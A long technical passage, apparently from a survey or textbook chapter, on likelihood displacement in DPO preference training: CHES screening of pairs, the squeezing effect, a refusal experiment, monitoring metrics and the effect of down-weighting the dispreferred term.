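"Unintentional Unalignment" tested the ranking by scoring every pair in UltraFeedback, taking groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and running DPO on each group separately. For all the models tested, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by the change in preferred log-probability. Groups with high scores showed severe displacement, while the preferred answers became more likely in groups with low scores. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

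Two other similarity measures failed the same test. The first, edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and earlier work had linked it to displacement. The second was the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. Most groups chosen by either measure showed a rise in preferred log-probability, whatever their rank.

Pairs with high CHES scores often have a dispreferred answer longer than the preferred one. This happens because the inner products between hidden embeddings in current models are nearly always positive (over 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer dispreferred answer adds more positive terms to the score. Length could therefore explain part of the score's success, and neither of the rival measures isolates it. Razin and colleagues define a length-normalised version, which divides the overlap by the product of the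 two lengths and the squared norm by the square of the preferred length.

### A refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two answers from the model itself. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both answers were refusals or neither was. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals.

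DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The mechanism resembles that of training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and compliant responses became more likely. Training never rewarded compliance over refusal and did not aim for helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

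When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training with DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from a range of models caused no displacement.

The filter has to discard most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. For this dataset, a simpler rule of discarding pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might achieve much of the same effect, because those pairs tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained on each same-type group separately, refusal rates dropped both times. A developer who already has refusal labels could try the simpler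 rule before computing any embeddings.

They do not claim that displacement usually does this much harm. DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, so they suggest that displacement is often benign in that setting. They leave open whether filtering by CHES would improve such models.

### Where the lost probability goes

If a policy drops one output and rescales the rest, the probability of every other output grows by the same factor. Removing an output with a probability of 0.2 multiplies the others by 1.25, so an output at 0.4 gains 0.1 and one at 0.04 gains only 0.01. The most likely outputs gain the most in absolute terms, and no remaining output loses probability.

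Gradient descent favours the likeliest output more strongly than this. A step that only lowers log π(y-) raises each of the other logits in proportion to its output's probability, so likely outputs also gain the most in log-probability and unlikely ones can lose. The effect depends on how likely y- was to begin with:

| Dispreferred output | Other outputs | Change in log-probability of the others, per unit step |
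|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.50) | 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | +0.44, +0.29, +0.19 |
| Unlikely (0.01) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 | +0.15, −0.15, −0.36 |

Lowering the probability of a likely output raises the probability of all the others, but lowering the probability of an unlikely output shifts probability from the rest to the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this second case the squeezing effect. They prove that in logistic regression the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. They add that squeezing is worse when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, as language models do.

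With free logits and a single pair, DPO has no squeezing effect because the proportional parts of the two terms cancel. They cancel only when both tokens share a softmax, which they do up to and including the first token where the two answers differ. After that, DPO pushes down each dispreferred token without raising a preferred token in the same context. Shared parameters can then spread the squeezing to similar contexts, including those in the preferred answer.

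To look for the effect, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. They tracked the log-probability of the preferred and dispreferred answers, several rephrasings of each, and answers to unrelated questions. Nearly all of these fell during DPO, but the log-probability rose for a string made by taking the model's most likely token at every position in the preferred answer. In the run they describe in detail, it rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of preferred answers had risen during supervised fine-tuning.

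The model would not necessarily give that string as an answer, because each token is predicted from the preferred answer's earlier words, not the string's own. The rise in its probability shows that the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

Their result is that the gain in probability goes mainly to the output the model already favoured, rather than to many poor ones. If earlier training made that output a good answer, the displacement may do little harm. But initial probability is not the only influence. In the "No" over "Never" runs, "Yes" gained probability because of its position relative to the update, and a rule based on initial probability alone would not single it out.

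*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to easy negatives, which are dispreferred answers that the model already ranks well below the preferred ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the sigmoid factor often does not shrink the dispreferred gradient enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the curvature of the loss, because lowering an answer's probability makes prediction errors grow fastest along the most sharply curved directions. It proposes an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature and leaves the training pairs unchanged.

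### Rival explanations

Before CHES, researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples or many tokens at once, and on the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues' single-token experiment shows that none of these is necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to learn one token for one prompt, yet the probability it assigned to the preferred token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The probability fell similarly in models that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

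A factor can make displacement worse without being necessary for it. Razin and colleagues accept that larger datasets worsen displacement, and show that extra examples can lower the likelihood of a preferred answer even when their answers are distinct from the two in its own pair. This fits the sampling-quality experiment, where displacement occurred with a batch but not with a single pair. Ren and Sutherland likewise found that longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO led to a steeper decline during DPO.

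Preferred answers do not inevitably become less likely in practice, since they became more likely in the low-CHES groups. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable because, for outputs sampled from the reference policy, the average log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. This identity is correct, but it applies to the preferred outputs only if they have the same distribution as the reference policy's outputs, which supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs may roughly bring about. Even then, it constrains an average over the whole distribution, and a finite training set can behave differently.

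Ren and Sutherland attribute much of the displacement to off-policy data, meaning answers written by people or other models. These answers are often unlikely under the model being trained, and squeezing is strongest for unlikely answers. Answers sampled from the model itself are more likely and should cause less squeezing. But the refusal experiment used the models' own answers and produced some of the worst displacement reported in this literature. Sampling from the model avoids very unlikely dispreferred answers but tends to produce two answers of the same kind.

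Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers has the most direct support as an explanation, because CHES, computed before training, predicted which groups of pairs would cause displacement. The probability of the dispreferred answer is a plausible second factor. It affects the size of g- in the first-order condition, but CHES does not include it.

### Screening pairs and choosing dispreferred outputs

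Computing CHES scores requires one forward pass over the dataset. The scores depend on the model, so a developer who changes the starting model has to compute them again. Computing the gradient overlap directly takes a backward pass for each answer. This is practical for a sample of a few hundred pairs, which the developer could use to check whether the CHES ranking holds for their model.

A screen that needs less computation uses the quality ratings that many datasets already contain. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in rating between the two answers and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The resulting models did worse as the difference shrank, but Pang and colleagues advise against discarding the close pairs. They apply DPO to pairs with a rating difference of at least 0.5 and use only the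 preferred answers from the other 7,387 for supervised fine-tuning. This combination beat plain DPO on three benchmarks. Two very different answers can be equally good, so a small rating difference does not imply a high CHES score. The result is therefore weak evidence about displacement, but the method offers a use for pairs that a CHES filter would reject.

Developers can also change where the dispreferred answers come from. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* reports experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each first trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions to programming problems. The DPO stage kept the preferred answers fixed and varied the source of the incorrect ones. All 18 configurations that used a smaller model's failures beat those that used the trained model's own. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average success rate rose from 59.73% to 63.28%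 as the share of failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0% to 100%.

An example from the paper suggests why. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest differs from the correct one in the part that matters. A program that returns the larger of zero and the correct answer is almost identical to the correct one, and such near misses are typical of a strong student. But incorrect answers needed some connection to the task. Shuffled tokens from other problems' code still helped more than gibberish of the same length, which added little beyond further training on the correct answers.

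The same study found that incorrect answers with a lower probability under the reference policy worked better than likelier ones from the same source. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model supplied the answers, the success rate on programming problems was 63.14% with the less likely ones and 61.88% with the likelier ones. This seems to conflict with the squeezing account, which predicts more damage from unlikely dispreferred answers. The two may be compatible, because the study did not measure the probability of preferred answers. An unlikely incorrect answer may also overlap less with the correct solution, and after imitation training, the model's most likely answer, which gains probability from squeezing, may well be a good one.

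Ren and Sutherland take the opposite approach and make the dispreferred answers more likely before DPO, by running supervised fine-tuning on both answers in each pair. DPO then pushes down outputs that are already fairly likely under the model. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against one trained the usual way, with either ChatGPT or Claude as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. By six epochs, these win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%.

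## Measuring displacement and judging whether it does harm

Screening pairs before training reduces the risk of displacement, but a developer still has to check for it while the model trains. The developer can track log-probabilities to see whether preferred outputs are becoming less likely, but also has to read what the model writes to judge whether the outputs that gained probability are better or worse.

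### What to log

| Measure | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio of preferred outputs | Whether they have become less likely than under the reference policy | Which outputs gained, and large falls in a few pairs |
| Mean log-ratio of dispreferred outputs | How far training has pushed them down | The same |
| Margin | The gap between the two log-ratios, times β | A fall in both |
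| Preference accuracy | The share of pairs with a positive margin | A fall in both, and the size of the gap |
| Entropy of next-token predictions | Whether the predictions are narrowing or spreading out | Whether the likely tokens are good ones |
| Samples from the model | Where the probability went | Rare failures |

These measurements should come from pairs kept out of training, because training repeatedly on the same pairs can change their log-probabilities in ways that do not carry over to new prompts. They should also be log-ratios, with the reference policy's log-probability subtracted, because a preferred answer with a log-probability of −300 may have started at −310 or at −250.

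In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two quantities that are both called accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred output has the higher log-ratio. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the preferred output the higher probability.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the dispreferred answer −50, and training lowers these to −65 and −58. The log-ratios are −5 and −8, so the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct in reward accuracy. But the preferred answer is about 150 times less likely than before training, and still about 1,100 times less likely than the dispreferred one.

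Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On AlpacaFarm, the figure for Zephyr-7B-DPO was 42%, or 54% after dividing each log-probability by the answer's length. Part of the reason is that DPO starts from the reference policy's ranking. If a share p of raters prefers y+ to y-, perfect training multiplies the reference policy's ratio of π(y+) to π(y-) by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that favours y- by 10 nats, the ranking flips only if more than 73% of raters prefer y+. Even so, perfect training would have raised Zephyr's accuracy to at least 90% across the range of β they tried, but they found that DPO rarely reverses a ranking in practice.

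*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) measures the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens at each position. It also tracks their combined probability, since a model can spread its predictions evenly over the top ten while shifting probability to thousands of unlikely tokens outside them.

Samples can also be used to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is not a term in the DPO loss. The average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the trained model's own answers is an unbiased estimate. It measures drift that the margin misses, but not the quality of the new outputs.

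### A log from GPT-2 Medium

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report the log-probability of whole answers, averaged over the 100 pairs:

| Epoch | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
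| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew elevenfold, and the average margin grew with it because the reference policy is frozen. A developer who watched only the margin would see steady improvement, even though the average preferred answer lost 61.1 nats of log-probability, which made it about 3 × 10^26 times less likely. The gap grew only because the dispreferred answers lost more, 178 nats.

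The preferred answers lost more log-probability in the 99 epochs after epoch 1 (33.3 nats) than in the next 900 (27.8 nats). At β = 0.1, the average margin would have grown by 4.2 by epoch 100, enough to bring the sigmoid factor close to 1% and nearly stop the updates from a typical pair. The preferred answers lost 0.44 nats for each nat the dispreferred answers lost up to epoch 100, and only 0.27 after that.

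The log starts at epoch 1 instead of before the first update, a gap that practitioners should avoid. The initial 11.7 therefore combines any difference the reference policy already had with the effect of the first epoch. The logged values also come from the training pairs, which this run, like the Qwen run by Cho and colleagues, repeats far more often than usual, so they are weak evidence of how large a fall to expect.

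A mean over all pairs does not show what is happening to the minority of hard pairs that drives the later updates. Sasaki and Sato measured how much each pair contributed to the updates by summing its sigmoid factor over training. In a run on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth accounted for 11% of the total after one epoch and 44% after 1,000 epochs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the share reached 52% within three epochs. The median and the lowest tenth of the preferred log-ratios are therefore worth logging alongside the mean.

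### Why one string can fall harmlessly

The answers in the GPT-2 log were always far too unlikely for the model to produce word for word, so the drop in their probability matters only as a sign of what happened to the answers it does produce.

An invented example with much larger probabilities shows how the same fall can go either way:

| | Reference policy | Benign outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
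| Preferred answer | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| An equally good paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Dispreferred answer | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Another bad answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In both outcomes the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.92 nats, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.154. The margin, both kinds of accuracy and the entropy are also the same. But the chance of a good answer rises from 50% to 88% in the benign outcome and falls to 18% in the harmful one. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.59 nats for the benign outcome and 0.87 for the harmful one. These differ only because the reference policy happened to give the paraphrase a higher probability than the bad answer.

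To check whether a drop in a preferred answer's probability reflects only a change in wording, one can score a few paraphrases alongside the original. Their probabilities can rise or fall. A response with a similar meaning gained probability in the single-pair experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, but most rephrasings lost probability in Ren and Sutherland's longer runs. If the paraphrases hold steady while the original falls, the change is probably one of wording. If they fall too, the result is ambiguous, because a question can have thousands of good answers, too many to score.

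The number of good answers depends on the task. A request for a poem has an enormous number, so making one less likely does little harm. A question with a one-word answer may have only two or three acceptable forms, and any probability they lose together must go to wrong answers. Safety training has a similar problem even with long answers, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, because the alternative to refusing is usually complying.

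Displacement can make models generalise worse, but it is not always harmful, because at least one training method benefits from it. Some researchers treat it as harmful in general. *LeanPO* (2025), which studies language models that take video as input, argues that displacement worsens generalisation by raising the probability of responses unrelated to either member of the pair.

### Using displacement on purpose

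*SSFO* (self-supervised faithfulness optimisation; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer from a document it has been given instead of from memory. The model answers each question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer with the document becomes the preferred output and the answer from memory the dispreferred one. This requires no human labels, and about 800 pairs are enough. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the document in the prompt for both answers.

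The preferred and dispreferred answers both became less likely during training, yet the model became more faithful to its documents. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the preferred answer, which the model wrote before training and which may include material from memory. It is therefore a "silver" answer that training can improve on, and lowering its probability frees probability for answers that follow the document more closely.

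To see where the probability went, they used MemoTrap, a set of prompts in which the model must give a well-known proverb an unusual ending. For example, it must end "If you want a thing done right, do it" with "right" instead of the memorised "yourself". After training, the requested word was more likely and the memorised word less likely. The two changes were correlated at −0.58, and the probabilities of the rest of the vocabulary barely changed.

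They then encouraged the effect by setting the dispreferred weight λ above 1, although most work on displacement recommends the opposite. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MemoTrap and on NQ-Swap, where the document contradicts what the model has memorised.

| Model | Test | Before training | λ = 1 | λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MemoTrap | 73.6 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
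| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 73.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MemoTrap | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Swap | 79.4 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MemoTrap | 34.3 | 37.2 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | NQ-Swap | 67.8 | 86.7 | 85.5 |

The larger weight helped in five of the six rows, but it slightly lowered Llama's score on FollowBench, a test of following instructions. Llama scored 2.54 before training, 2.70 with λ = 1 and 2.50 with the larger weight.

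These results show that a model can improve while its preferred outputs become less likely. They are weaker evidence that this fall caused the improvement. A larger λ also trains the model more strongly against answering from memory, which the tests penalise, and that alone might account for the gains. The method also depends on an unusual kind of pair, where the dispreferred answer has a specific fault and the preferred answer has a milder version of it. If the preferred answer were carefully written by a human, the model would gain less from moving away from it.

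### Whether higher likelihood predicts better outputs

Shi and colleagues tested whether models that give preferred outputs a higher probability write better answers, as they would if displacement were always harmful. They trained two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each loss. During training they recorded the average log-probability per token on held-out answers. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' responses to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

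As the likelihood of preferred answers rose, the model's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to rise and then fall, and a quadratic curve fitted the points with about 25% less error than a straight line. A larger gap between preferred and dispreferred answers did not reliably help. For DPO and IPO, very large gaps were associated with worse results after about 1,000 steps. Answer length does not seem to explain the pattern, even though reward models often favour long answers, because length had no significant correlation with likelihood.

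On two sets of factual trivia questions, however, scores rose with the likelihood of preferred answers. This fits the point about one-word answers, which have few good alternatives to gain the lost probability. On open-ended prompts, a slightly lower likelihood went with more varied outputs, which Shi and colleagues think helped the models handle new prompts.

Entropy was a more useful warning sign than likelihood. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy over the top ten tokens rose at first, as the model gave more probability to alternatives to the preferred wording. It later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The squeezing effect would also be expected to lower entropy. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the top ten tokens shrank and the outputs became more random, a failure that entropy alone would not have revealed.

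The study is limited because it relied on a reward model to judge quality and all its models came from one family. But other work from 2024 is consistent with its findings. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference policy, but moved in opposite directions once the model was too far from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation, where quality drops as training moves the model further from the reference policy, for three preference losses and models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

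A more recent paper, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked displacement and quality through the same run. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, SquaredPO and χPO, another loss designed to stay closer to the reference policy. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with the original model's. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary.

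| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After one epoch, preferred summaries had lost more probability under DPO than under SquaredPO, but DPO's win rate was slightly higher. The two models scored about the same on two general benchmarks. With more training, the probability of preferred summaries kept falling under DPO and its win rate collapsed, whereas SquaredPO limited the fall and maintained its win rate. The paper's theory predicts that χPO's resistance to displacement lies between that of the other two methods, and its results also fell between theirs.

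This is the best evidence here that severe displacement and poor outputs occur together, but it does not prove that one causes the other. The three losses differ in how strongly they limit all changes to the model, including overfitting unrelated to displacement. The run also used β = 0.01, a tenth of the usual default, which lets DPO move far from the original model. No method improved much on that model, so the experiment is better evidence about damage from overtraining than about what a developer gives up by preventing displacement.

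### Deciding whether a run needs correcting

No fixed threshold on the preferred log-ratio would work for every run, because the same fall in the log-ratio can accompany better or worse outputs. A fall is more useful as a reason to inspect the samples.

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred pairs and about 500 prompts. Save the reference policy's log-probabilities on the pairs and its answers to the prompts.
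2. At each checkpoint, compute the mean, median and lowest tenth of the preferred log-ratios, together with the entropy and combined probability of the top ten tokens. If all of these are steady, displacement is unlikely to be the cause of any problem with the outputs.
3. If the preferred log-ratios or the top-ten probability are falling, or the entropy has started to fall after rising, generate new answers to the saved prompts. Have a judge compare them with the reference policy's answers without knowing which is which. With 500 comparisons, a win rate between about 46% and 54% could be chance.
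4. Test separately any behaviour that has to survive training, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering in the user's language. A general set of prompts may contain too few relevant cases to reveal a failure.
5. If the outputs are as good as before or better, leave the loss alone and keep checking, since a harmless fall after one epoch can become a harmful one by the fourth.
6. If the outputs are worse, go back to the last good checkpoint. When that checkpoint already does what the training was for, stopping there is the cheapest correction. When it doesn't, change the pairs or the loss and train again.

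## What a smaller weight on the dispreferred term changes

The simplest change to the loss is to give the dispreferred term a weight λ below 1. This raises the penalty for lowering the preferred output's probability relative to the benefit of lowering the dispreferred output's, but the preferred output's probability can still fall. How much a given λ protects against this depends on the kind of policy, the training pair and where the weight appears in the formula.

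### From distances to log-ratios

The weight comes from robotics. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, introduced DPPO, which scores a policy by how close its actions are to those in each segment. The distance d is the average, over the steps of a segment, of the expected straight-line distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The loss for a pair is

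L_DPPO = −log σ( λ · d- − d+ )

where d+ is the distance to the preferred segment and d- the distance to the dispreferred one. At λ = 1, adding the same amount to both distances changes nothing, so a policy can drift away from both segments at no cost. An and colleagues added λ, set between 0 and 1, to close this gap. If both distances grow by 3 and λ is 0.5, the quantity inside the sigmoid falls by 1.5 and the loss rises.

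Hejna and colleagues adapted the weight for CPL, where log-probabilities take the place of distances:

L_CPL(λ) = −log σ( α · Σ γ^t log π(a_t+ | s_t+) − λ · α · Σ γ^t log π(a_t- | s_t-) )

In an appendix, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) applies the same weight to log-ratios, using a reference policy trained by imitation. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, is the language-model version. It uses the weighted DPO loss introduced earlier, with the margin β · [ρ(y+) − λ · ρ(y-)]. This loss matches the appendix version of CPL when the segments are one step long and start from the same state.

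Yang and colleagues write the weight as f(λ) and cite neither robotics paper. They reduce the weight for a different reason, which is that the two answers in a language dataset are often nearly the same. In one UltraFeedback pair, both answers are "Female." Under standard DPO, the model learns nothing from such a pair because the two log-ratios always cancel. At λ = 0.5, half of the log-ratio remains, so training makes the answer more likely.

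### Breaking ties between policies

A short rearrangement shows what the weight does:

log π(y+) − λ · log π(y-) = λ · [log π(y+) − log π(y-)] + (1 − λ) · log π(y+)

The weighted margin is a mixture of the ordinary gap and the preferred output's log-probability, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively at λ = 0.9. Supervised fine-tuning also maximises this log-probability, but here it is inside the sigmoid, so its contribution to the gradient shrinks as the weighted margin grows.

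Hejna and colleagues prove a related proposition about ties. Take one policy and two comparisons with the same standard CPL loss. If the preferred segment in the first comparison has a higher discounted log-probability than the one in the second, the first comparison has the lower weighted loss. The proof takes three steps:

1. The function −log σ is strictly decreasing, so equal losses mean equal margins.
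2. If the first preferred segment scores higher by δ, the first dispreferred segment must also score higher by δ, or the margins would differ.
3. The first weighted margin is therefore higher by α · (δ − λδ) = α · (1 − λ) · δ. This is positive when λ is below 1, so the weighted loss is lower.

During training, the policy changes while the comparisons stay fixed, so it is more useful to compare two policies on the same pair, and the same algebra applies. In the three-action example with evenly split judges, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both had a loss of 0.693 per comparison. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, their losses are 0.881 and 1.426, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) is the only optimum.

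The weight therefore breaks ties. Over a whole dataset, however, the proposition shows which of two tied policies has the lower loss only if one gives every preferred output at least as much probability as the other does.

The weighted loss also does not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probabilities of the two possible judgements on a pair add up to 1. For the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) at λ = 0.5, the weighted loss gives each judgement 0.414, for a total of 0.83.

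A smaller weight on the dispreferred term distorts the fit. Suppose judges prefer action 1 to action 2 in three-quarters of comparisons, and a third action is never compared. With α = 1, the standard loss (λ = 1) sets the odds between the first two actions at exactly 3 to 1 but leaves the unseen action's probability open. The optimal probabilities for the three actions are about (0.77, 0.23, 0) with λ = 0.5 and about (0.70, 0.30, 0) with λ = 0, so both smaller weights rule out the unseen action but get the odds slightly wrong. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the expert's optimal policy from unlimited comparisons, but their proof is for λ = 1. They present the weight as a regulariser for finite datasets.

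### The exchange rate

Policies can still tie when the weight λ is below 1. For a single comparison, the row of the matrix X changes from (1, −1, 0) to (1, −λ, 0), so the null space of X now contains (λ, 1, 0). Two policies tie when their preferred log-probabilities differ by λ nats for every nat of difference in their dispreferred log-probabilities.

The weight λ sets how many nats log π(y+) can fall for each nat that log π(y-) falls without raising the loss. If training lowers log π(y+) by F+ nats and log π(y-) by F- nats, the weighted margin changes in proportion to λ · F- − F+. The loss falls if λ is greater than the break-even weight, F+ / F-. For a given pair, this break-even weight is the same with or without a reference policy, because the reference policy's log-probabilities are constants.

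In the earlier example, moving from policy A = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to policy B = (0.04, 0.001, 0.959) divides the preferred output's probability by 15 and the dispreferred output's by 300. The two policies score equally when the weight on the dispreferred term is ln 15 / ln 300, or about 0.47.

| λ | Loss of policy A | Loss of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.583 |
| 0.25 | 0.804 | 1.695 |

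Halving the weight shrinks the advantage of policy B but does not remove it. At λ = 0.25, policy A has the lower loss.

For the GPT-2 log from Sasaki and Sato, the same arithmetic gives a break-even weight of 61.1 / 178, or about 0.34. The break-even weight was 0.44 up to epoch 100 and 0.27 afterwards, so a weight of 0.35 would have penalised the early movement and still rewarded the later movement. These figures come from a run at λ = 1 and are not recommended settings, because a run with a smaller weight would have taken different steps.

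### Why a softmax policy can still reach zero loss

Policy B has a higher loss than policy A at λ = 0.25 only because its dispreferred probability is not low enough. The next table shows how far that probability must fall for policy B to match policy A's loss, with the preferred probability held at 0.04.

| λ | Dispreferred probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 |
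| 0.1 | 5 × 10^−13 |
| 0 | No value is low enough |

For any positive λ, the term −λ · log π(y-) grows without limit as the probability of the dispreferred output approaches zero. The loss then approaches zero, even if the probability of the preferred output stays at 0.04 or one in a billion. The result by Fisch and colleagues about optimal policies that rarely produce a preferred output therefore still holds for any positive λ. A smaller λ only makes such policies harder to reach.

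How much harder depends on the length of the outputs. A fall from 0.30 to 0.000006 is 11 nats, which is a lot for a single token but very little for a whole answer. With long answers, then, λ has to protect the preferred output by changing the direction of the training steps, and a developer should not expect it to do so by moving the optimum.

### A finite optimum for a Gaussian policy

Continuous actions are different. In the earlier Gaussian example, with the preferred action at 0 and the dispreferred one at 1, the mean μ drifted away from both actions forever at λ = 1. With a weight, the margin is, up to a constant,

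m = [λ · (1 − μ)² − μ²] / 2

The squared terms no longer cancel. For λ below 1, the margin has a single peak, at

μ = −λ / (1 − λ)

At the best mean, the pull towards the preferred action equals the weighted push away from the dispreferred one. When λ = 0.5, the best mean is −1, where the pull is 1 and the weight halves the push from 2 to 1.

| λ | Best mean | Density at the preferred action, relative to its peak |
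|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −9 | 3 × 10^−18 |
| 0.75 | −3 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every weight below 1 gives a finite optimum, but that optimum can still be a very poor policy. At λ = 0.9, for example, the optimal mean is nine times as far from the preferred action as the dispreferred action is.

Kobayashi (2024), in *Revisiting Experience Replayable Conditions*, describes a similar instability in ordinary reinforcement learning. When the repulsion from bad behaviour is stronger than the attraction to good behaviour, the policy updates diverge. To prevent this, Kobayashi considers excluding the samples responsible or suppressing the repulsion, as a smaller λ does.

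In several dimensions, setting λ below 1 also constrains the mean in the directions that one comparison left free, such as the six for the seven-jointed arm. Moving the mean in any of these directions away from the line through the two actions now lowers the margin.

This result depends on the fixed width. If the network can also shrink the variance, it can centre a very narrow Gaussian at −λ / (1 − λ). The density then falls towards zero at both actions, but faster at the dispreferred one, and the weighted margin again grows without limit.

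DPPO does not have this problem. Moving the policy a distance r away from the preferred action adds r to d+ and at most r to d-, so the quantity inside the sigmoid falls by at least (1 − λ) · r. For two actions in the same state, the best policy therefore sits on the preferred action for every λ below 1. The log-density of a Gaussian depends on the squared distance, which a move away from both actions increases more for the farther one. With a weight of 0.5, the best DPPO policy is centred on the preferred action, while the best Gaussian CPL policy is centred one unit beyond it.

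### The weights that raise one output and lower the other

An optimum matters less if training stops long before reaching it, as it does in language models. What matters then is the direction of each step. With a weight λ, a small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: ‖g+‖² − λ · ⟨g+, g-⟩

dispreferred: ⟨g+, g-⟩ − λ · ‖g-‖²

If the gradient overlap ⟨g+, g-⟩ is positive, the preferred output rises and the dispreferred one falls when

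⟨g+, g-⟩ / ‖g-‖² < λ < ‖g+‖² / ⟨g+, g-⟩

The earlier example had squared norms of 1 and 4 and an overlap of 1.5, which gives a range from 0.375 to 0.667.

| λ | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −1.70 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | +0.63 | +0.50 | +0.13 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

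When the dispreferred term has a weight of λ = 0.8, the probability of the preferred output still falls, but more slowly. At λ = 0.25, the probabilities of both outputs rise. Below 0.2, the probability of the dispreferred output rises faster than that of the preferred one, and the model gets worse at distinguishing the two.

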